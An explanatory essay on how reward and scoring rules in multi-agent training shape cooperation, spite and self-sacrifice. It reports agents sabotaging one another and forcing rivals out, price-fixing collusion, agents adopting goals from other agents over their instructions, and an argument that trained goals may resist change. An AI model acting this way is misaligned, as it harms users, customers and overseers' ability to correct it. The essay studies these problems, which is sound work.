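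Ordinary training worked poorly in the larger games because agents judged contracts before they had learned to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents to play under random contracts, then froze those playing policies and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. In Harvest, Cleanup and the ambulance game, this did better than both selfish training and gifting, except in Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to avoid interfering with each other. It also often beat a central controller. No method could beat a perfect controller, so those wins partly reflect how hard it is to train a controller for many agents.

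The researchers designed the contracts by hand, which made learning much easier. The agents in Cleanup only had to agree on a price for cleaning, not discover that cleaning was worth paying for. They also couldn't break a contract, because signing it changed their rewards.

### Language models with contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. They prove a general result for one-shot games that have an equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. Each of these mechanisms can sustain the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium:

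- *Repetition:* the same players meet again, with a high enough chance of another round.
- *Reputation:* players change partners but see their new partner's past games and those of its earlier partners. Again, another round must be likely enough.
- *Mediation:* players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them. For example, it cooperates for everyone if all of them delegate, and otherwise defects for those who did.
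- *Contracts:* a player that does its part collects a payment from every other player. If the payment exceeds anything a player could gain by deviating, doing one's part is dominant. When everyone does, the payments cancel, as in the example with 2.5 points.

This guarantee is weaker than Christoffersen and colleagues' because it doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If every player expects the others to reject every contract and defect, no player can do better by accepting alone.

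In the experiment, six language models from 2024 and 2025 played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game, with instructions to maximize their own points. For mediation and contracts, each model wrote a proposal, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

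| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mechanisms differ widely in practice, even though they share a proof. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives explicitly, while a reputation has to be interpreted. The models responded oddly to reputations, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

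The results after selection are encouraging, but the simulation only changed the proportions of six fixed models, so it can't predict what would happen if a developer trained a new model to exploit the contracts.

Some models already did much better with contracts than others. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. A small Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. These averages are very noisy, and Claude's score recovered in the selected population, but they still suggest that an agent can lose by signing a contract, as Chelărescu's payer did in Cleanup.

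The software that ran the games made every payment and carried out the mediator's plan, so no model could break an agreement. The software also treated a point as worth the same to the agent paying it and the agent receiving it. Agents trading on the internet would need somebody to check what each had done and collect the money. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such transfers are often impossible, and warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude. In their pricing game, for example, "full cooperation" means that two sellers both keep their prices high, which is bad for customers. Tewolde and colleagues propose publishing a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, listing its requirements, guarantees and observed failures.

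### Diminishing reward

A designer can also make an agent less greedy without payments or agreements, by changing how the agent's own score counts. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, reduce the reward for each further unit an agent takes within a short period:

$$R = x \cdot F(I)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's score on this step and $I$ is the total it collected over the last few steps. One version uses $F(I) = e^{-I/\tau}$. With $\tau = 2$, four apples in quick succession are worth 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. A simpler version gives full value until $I$ passes a limit and nothing after that, and a third gives −1 beyond the limit. Each version uses only the agent's own recent total, so agents don't have to share scores.

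Sun and colleagues tested diminishing rewards on agents of unequal speed. In their version of Gathering, played on a five-by-five grid, one agent could take two steps for every one the other took. The faster agent took most of the apples under ordinary rewards, but the slower one got considerably more under diminishing rewards. The results were similar with three agents and in a game of chasing prey. The form of diminishing reward with a simple cutoff was the easiest to adjust.

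The effect nearly disappeared when apples were scarce, because the faster agent seldom collected enough in a few steps to reach the limit. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they didn't want to force equal shares. But the method therefore gives the slower agent little protection when apples are scarce, which is when that agent has the most to lose.

The weight on others is still 0 under this rule. The faster agent leaves an apple because the apple is temporarily worth little or nothing to it, whether or not anyone else wants it. Leaving apples can reduce total collection, since a new apple appears only after somebody has taken the old one. Diminishing reward also gives no agent a reason to clean a river. It should weaken the motive for driving rivals away from food, but the experiments couldn't test that because these games had no way to attack.

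### Ranking entrants without rewarding spite

Researchers often look for good cooperative strategies by holding a tournament in which every entrant plays every other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that ranking entrants by total score to pick a winner gives them a reason to hurt each other, even if the game itself doesn't.

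Suppose four entrants play each other once. A is slightly better than the rest and earns 11 points per match, while B, C and D earn 10. D can also give up 1 point in a match to destroy 8 of its opponent's points. Under own reward this would be pointless. The table gives the totals for a full tournament, and for one in which A and D play only against B and C:

| Entrant | Everyone meets, D plays fair | Everyone meets, D spoils | Two groups, D plays fair | Two groups, D spoils |
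|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| C | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| D | 30 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

In the full tournament, D wins by spoiling, although its own total falls from 30 to 27. Someone using the results to find a cooperative strategy would therefore choose D, the only entrant that destroyed points.

The last two columns follow Oesterheld's proposal. The organizers split the entrants into two groups at random. Each entrant plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. D now competes with A for first place but never plays A. Lowering B's and C's scores can't improve D's rank, and the point D gives up in each match to do so can only hurt it.

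Paying entrants in proportion to their points would also remove the incentive to harm rivals, and Oesterheld considers this the most principled approach. However, it rewards people merely for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the tournament under gambling laws. Organizers also can't control who gets the prestige, which often matters more to entrants than the money.

In the two-group design, each entrant faces only about half as many opponents, so its score measures its strategy less reliably. As in other ranked tournaments, a prize for first place still favors risky strategies over ones with a better average score. An entrant acting alone has no reason to spoil its opponents' scores, but a team with an entry in each group could use one to attack the other's competitors.

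Observers may also ignore the division into groups. If the organizers publish the strategies, anyone can run a tournament with all of them and announce a different winner. If they publish only the scores, people can compare the two groups' winners, and entrants who expect this have a reason to be spiteful again. Oesterheld considers publishing each score relative to the best in its group. But if both groups contain a strategy that always defects, comparing its scores in the two groups could reveal roughly how the groups compare. Publishing only the rankings would be safer, but nobody could tell whether second place was close to first.

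How much ranking rewards harming rivals depends on the tournament. With two entrants, ranking makes the game zero-sum. With many, harming a random opponent is unlikely to improve an entrant's rank, because that opponent is probably not a close competitor. The incentive is stronger if two leading entrants can recognize each other. Oesterheld guesses that spite made little difference in past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offered few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself, and expects more such opportunities in complex games.

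## Whether agents keep the habits their scoring taught them

An agent rewarded for its lead over a rival learns to hurt the rival, because that widens the lead. If the designer then moves the agent to a game in which only its own points count, it might stop attacking, or it might keep attacking and earn fewer points.

Whether an agent keeps its habits depends a lot on whether it is still learning. Zhao and colleagues' selfish predators became worse hunters when further training divided the catch equally, so the new rule weakened the old habit. A policy that no longer updates can't adjust in this way. Piche and colleagues' models that had trained on summed scores kept cooperating with greedy partners, although acting greedily would have earned them more.

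In both cases the agents were playing the game they had trained on, and it's harder to predict what they would do in an unfamiliar one. Skills can carry over. Bansal and colleagues' sumo wrestlers kept their balance in simulated wind, and zero-sum self-play improved the reasoning of Liu and colleagues' language models. But a wrestler that learns to keep its balance doesn't necessarily also acquire an inclination to push. Training doesn't always produce the skills, either. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that rewards for winning or losing don't reliably teach language models to work out who is on whose side in games with hidden roles.

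### From relative scoring to a preference for harm

So far, spite has meant the act of giving up points to lower another agent's score. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) instead define it as a preference: an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. An agent that destroys a rival's tokens only because its reward depends on its lead over that rival doesn't meet this definition, but it would if it had come to pursue the destruction for its own sake.

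They suggest that selecting agents on relative performance could turn the action into the preference. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers train several agents together and keep whichever has the highest score.
2. Harming the others makes an agent more likely to come first, even if its own score stays the same.
3. "Harm the others" is therefore a good stand-in for what the selection favors, and training may instill the stand-in as a motive.
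4. Motives from early in training may settle into a fairly stable goal.
5. Agents generally act to preserve their goals, so this one may outlast the scoring rule that produced it.

The first two steps are just arithmetic about harm. The argument could easily fail at the third, because training rewards behavior, and several motives can produce the same behavior. One agent might try to increase its lead in any game it plays, another might attack any rival within range, and a third might try to raise whatever score the current game uses. If attacking always raised an agent's score during training, their results could be identical. But if each agent then played a game scored only on its own points, and could give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's, the first two would do it and the third wouldn't.

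Macé and colleagues themselves have doubts about the later steps. If early motives shape the final goal, a designer who wants to prevent spite has to predict which motives training will produce and how they will combine. Either prediction may be impossible. Neural networks might never learn motives that refer to other agents' preferences, or such motives might have no effect on the final goal.

Alternatively, early motives may hardly matter, and the result may depend only on which policies score best and which of those a network learns most easily. Relative scoring could still produce spite in that case, since an agent that had fully adopted the training objective would care about beating others. But training might instead produce an agent that pursues an unrelated goal and only acts as though it shared the training objective. Changing the scoring rule would then have little effect. Macé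 and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a system whose goals have already gone wrong, and say only that current knowledge doesn't rule it out.

On their account, spite may also have sources other than relative scoring. In a game like Chicken, others swerve if they expect an agent to go straight no matter what, so an inclination to harm can benefit an agent by changing what others expect of it. Agents that imitate people may copy retaliation that benefited nobody. Training can also fail to correct excessive punishment. If two agents follow the policy "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever" and both cooperate throughout training, neither ever carries out the threat, so training never makes it less harsh. An agent could therefore be very cooperative in training and still respond in an extreme way to the first defector it meets afterward.

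Evidence from humans suggests that conditional spite is more likely than unconditional spite. People rarely want to impose large costs on others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal. People also often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

Macé and colleagues propose selecting models on absolute performance, rewarding agents somewhat for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Oesterheld's two-group tournament has a similar aim, though it keeps the ranking and changes who plays whom. However, designers do want some punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent made cooperation worthwhile for its partner by retaliating, and a test for spite would have to distinguish such measured retaliation from harm for its own sake. A less spiteful agent might also get worse deals from rivals who no longer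 feared it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often would not know how spiteful the agent was.

### How spite can spread without paying

Biologists and philosophers have also studied how spite could survive evolution when it hurts both parties. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), Fulker, Forber and colleagues modeled agents that change both how they behave and whom they interact with. Spite could spread in this model even though it never benefited the spiteful agent in any single encounter.

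A simpler calculation shows how that is possible in principle. Suppose a spiteful agent pays 1 point in each encounter to take 3 points' worth of value away from its partner, and a fair agent does nothing. If a spiteful agent meets another spiteful one with probability $q_s$, and a fair agent meets a spiteful one with probability $q_f$, their average scores per encounter are

$$\text{spiteful: } -1 - 3q_s \qquad \text{fair: } -3q_f$$

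The spiteful agents do better on average when $3(q_f - q_s) > 1$, where $q_f$ and $q_s$ are the probabilities that a fair agent and a spiteful agent, respectively, meet a spiteful one. This never happens with random mixing, because the two probabilities are about equal. But if spiteful agents meet each other only 20 percent of the time, while fair agents meet spiteful ones 80 percent of the time, spiteful agents average −1.6 and fair agents −2.4. Agents that copy whoever is doing best will then copy the spiteful ones, and everyone ends up worse off.

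Whether this applies to trained agents depends on how they learn. An independent learner compares the rewards from its own actions rather than comparing itself with its neighbors. A spiteful agent in the example would get −0.6 instead of −1.6 by leaving its usual partners alone, so ordinary trial and error would teach it to stop if those partners stayed the same. Training that copies the best-placed members of a population is closer to the calculation, and it is also the kind of selection that worries Macé and colleagues.

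These models show that spite can give an agent an advantage and spread as a result. They can't establish that a neural network would acquire spite as a preference, because the agents in them are only labelled spiteful and have no motives that could carry over to a different game.

### Shared reward and self-sacrifice

Shared reward might leave agents with the opposite habit, helping others rather than harming them. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, some agents risked their own results to help a group, while others declined to take part. It isn't obvious why any agent would give up a result, since reinforcement learning is supposed to make agents better at getting rewards.

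One hypothesis is that OpenAI had trained copies of the model together on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each have a problem to solve, and each agent's reward is the number of correct answers in the group. An agent working alone succeeds 10 percent of the time. One agent could abandon its own problem to test an approach that will probably fail, and tell the others what it learned, which raises their chances to 20 percent each. The expected number of correct answers rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If each agent were rewarded only for its own answer, the agent that did this would lose its 10 percent chance of a reward and gain nothing.

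In general, let $p$ be the agent's own chance of success and $q$ the amount by which its sacrifice raises each of the other $n-1$ agents' chances. With a weight of $w$ on each of the others, giving up pays when

$$w > \frac{p}{(n-1)\,q}$$

The threshold in the example is 1/4, so a shared reward, at $w = 1$, favors the sacrifice. If the agent had a 90 percent chance of solving its own problem, the threshold would be 2.25, above $w = 1$, and the agent should finish its own work. Shared reward should therefore teach agents to give up hard problems when others can use what they find, rather than to help indiscriminately.

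Evolution is a fairly natural comparison. An animal that dies to save four relatives, each with a 50 percent chance of carrying the same gene, leaves two copies of the gene on average instead of one. Copies of a model are even more closely related, because they share one set of parameters and the same update changes all of them. The problem of posthumous credit is also similar, since a team's later reward can reinforce an agent's death.

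None of this makes the sacrifice worthwhile in an evaluation that scores each agent separately, so the hypothesis also depends on the agents having done what worked in training without checking whether it still made sense. This is the same kind of step as the third and fourth in the argument about spite, and the same doubts apply. The agents must also have had scores of their own to sacrifice during training. A helper that only reports to another agent and never submits its own answer has no score to give up, so training models to delegate wouldn't be enough to teach them this habit.

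### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents collaborated although they had no tools for it. OpenAI believes this behavior began as a generalization from multi-agent training. It says most of its training and evaluation settings are meant to keep agents apart, but for some fraction of samples it lets models delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate.

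That is a direct statement from the developer that a habit carried over from one kind of training setting to another. But the habit is collaboration, and agents can have selfish reasons to collaborate. Two agents that swap useful information may both score higher, even if each is trying to raise only its own score. Only the sacrifices need an explanation beyond self-interest, and OpenAI's account gives no formula for how it rewarded agents that worked together.

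*Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an October 2026 article in Understanding AI, adds a few details from interviews with Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI. Brown said that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. That encouragement could be a pooled reward, an instruction, or a reward for the quality of one joint answer. The group-reward scheme is therefore still an inference, and so is any claim that it caused the sacrifices.

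Brown also described the reverse problem in earlier reasoning models, which had trained alone. Messages from other agents distracted them, so they seemed to prefer working by themselves. If that's right, training alone also left a habit, though this isn't evidence about scoring rules in particular.

Supporters of the hypothesis point out that OpenAI has used team rewards before, for its Dota 2 and hide-and-seek agents. This is weak evidence, since those were small specialized networks from years earlier. Another argument is that Anthropic's agents cooperated less smoothly in published experiments, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't produce this kind of teamwork. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a set of Minecraft contests, in one of which teams of OpenAI's GPT agents beat teams of Claude agents by six games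 to one. The organizers thought the GPT agents acted more like a hive. But the two companies' models differ in too many ways for either comparison to isolate the effect of the reward, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the difference comes from the scoring in training.

### Requests from other agents

A rival explanation is that the agent learned to follow requests, which requires no group reward. Some published training methods reward a helper agent according to the final result of the agent that directs it. Training reinforces the helper for carrying out the requests that appear in its environment, which it can do without understanding the overall goal. Such an agent might later give up its own result because another agent asked it to.

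OpenAI's account fits this rather well. The company lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of four patterns behind the July event, and says its agents aren't careful enough about whom they collaborate with. It is now building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions, a sensible remedy if requests were a large part of the problem.

If shared reward taught an agent to make sacrifices, it should give up more when doing so would help the group more, whether or not anyone asks. If the agent learned to follow requests instead, its behavior should depend on who asks and how insistently, even when the benefit is small. The reported behavior seems to include some of each, so agents may have learned both habits.

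There are other possible explanations. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often help their group even when it leaves them worse off. And where helping takes nothing from the helper, as in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, a small influence could make an indifferent agent generous, though that wouldn't explain self-sacrifice.

In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese summary of one of the interviews, 许 reports that Brown sees the core problem as the models' misaligned values, not the multi-agent design as such. Cooperative agents can work together on the right task or pursue the wrong reward together. This fits either explanation, because the value of a habit of helping one's group depends on what the group is doing.

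### Sabotage without competing scores

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that sabotage is not a reliable sign of relative scoring, even if relative scoring can teach agents to harm each other. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to each convert the same program into a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed, and they were not scored against each other. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

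Every model tested soon treated the other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had apologized, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide.

No agent needed to put a negative weight on the others' success to behave this way. Their instructions never mentioned a contest but together created one, because the program could end up in only one language, so at most one of the three agents could succeed. Stopping the other two therefore improved an agent's own chances. Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering, whose rewards counted only their own apples, removed rivals for a similar reason.

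The truces don't show a positive weight either. Suppose a fight among three equally capable agents leaves nobody successful 40 percent of the time. Each agent then has a 20 percent chance of completing its task by fighting, and a one-in-three chance if all three stop and let a human choose. An agent that cares only about its own task should prefer the truce if it expects the others to keep it. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that success depends partly on whether a model considers how others see the situation and will react. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. That is harder to explain by an agent's interest in its own task alone, because a loser that kept fighting might still have won.

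A second experiment in the same report supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gave three to eight agents identical costs in a simulated market and had each maximize its own profit. The agents began to fix prices almost immediately when they could talk in private, and matched each other's prices even when they couldn't. An agent that cared only about its lead over the others would gain nothing from keeping everyone's prices high. Concern for their own results can explain why agents turned to sabotage when their aims were incompatible and to collusion when they had a common interest.

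These results suggest that zero-sum rewards aren't the only cause, but they may still have contributed. Anthropic compared different models, not different training rewards, and competitive training could have made the agents quicker to see hostility where there was none. Training on human writing could have had the same effect. Macé and colleagues mention that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, and a model that imitates people could pick up the same mistake.

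### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes only the scoring rule. Researchers could train groups of identical copies of one language model on the same problems, with the same ability to send messages. Some groups would train on own reward, some on shared reward and some on relative score. Others would train as helpers, rewarded for carrying out another agent's requests. The researchers would then stop all learning and test every group on unfamiliar tasks, with clear instructions that each agent's result counts only for itself.

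To test for self-sacrifice, they would offer an agent the chance to give up its own result, and vary separately how much this helps others and whether anyone asks for it:

| Situation | If shared reward left the habit | If the agent learned to follow requests |
|---|---|---|
| Large benefit to others, nobody asks | Gives up its result | Keeps its result |
| Small benefit to others, another agent asks | Keeps its result | Gives up its result |
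| Large benefit to others, another agent asks | Gives up its result | Gives up its result |

The third situation, which is probably the most common in practice, can't distinguish the two.

A test for spite could let the agent give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a stranger's, in a single encounter with no audience. The attack can't deter anyone or build a reputation there, so an agent that pursues its own points should refuse. If agents trained on relative score accept much more often than agents trained on other scores, they have kept the habit after the scoring rule stopped applying. Repeating the test with a partner that has just defected would detect vengefulness that a test with strangers would miss.

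Anthropic's conflict scenario could serve as a third test, run with both incompatible and compatible tasks. If agents trained on their own reward sabotage each other as often as those trained on relative score when their tasks are incompatible, the conflict is enough to explain the behavior. If only the agents trained on relative score sabotage each other when the tasks are compatible, that training has had a lasting effect.

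Comparing agents trained under different scoring rules would take several training runs per rule, because runs with the same reward can end very differently, as Piche and colleagues' did. The agents trained under each rule would also need to be about equally skilled by the end, since an unskilled agent can look harmless only because it is bad at harming rivals.

A small version looks affordable. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to training language models to work in groups, includes an example that takes about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50. At that price, ten runs for each of the four kinds of training would cost around $2,000, plus the cost of the tests. But small models may not form the stable goals that Macé and colleagues have in mind, so a negative result would be weak evidence about the largest models.
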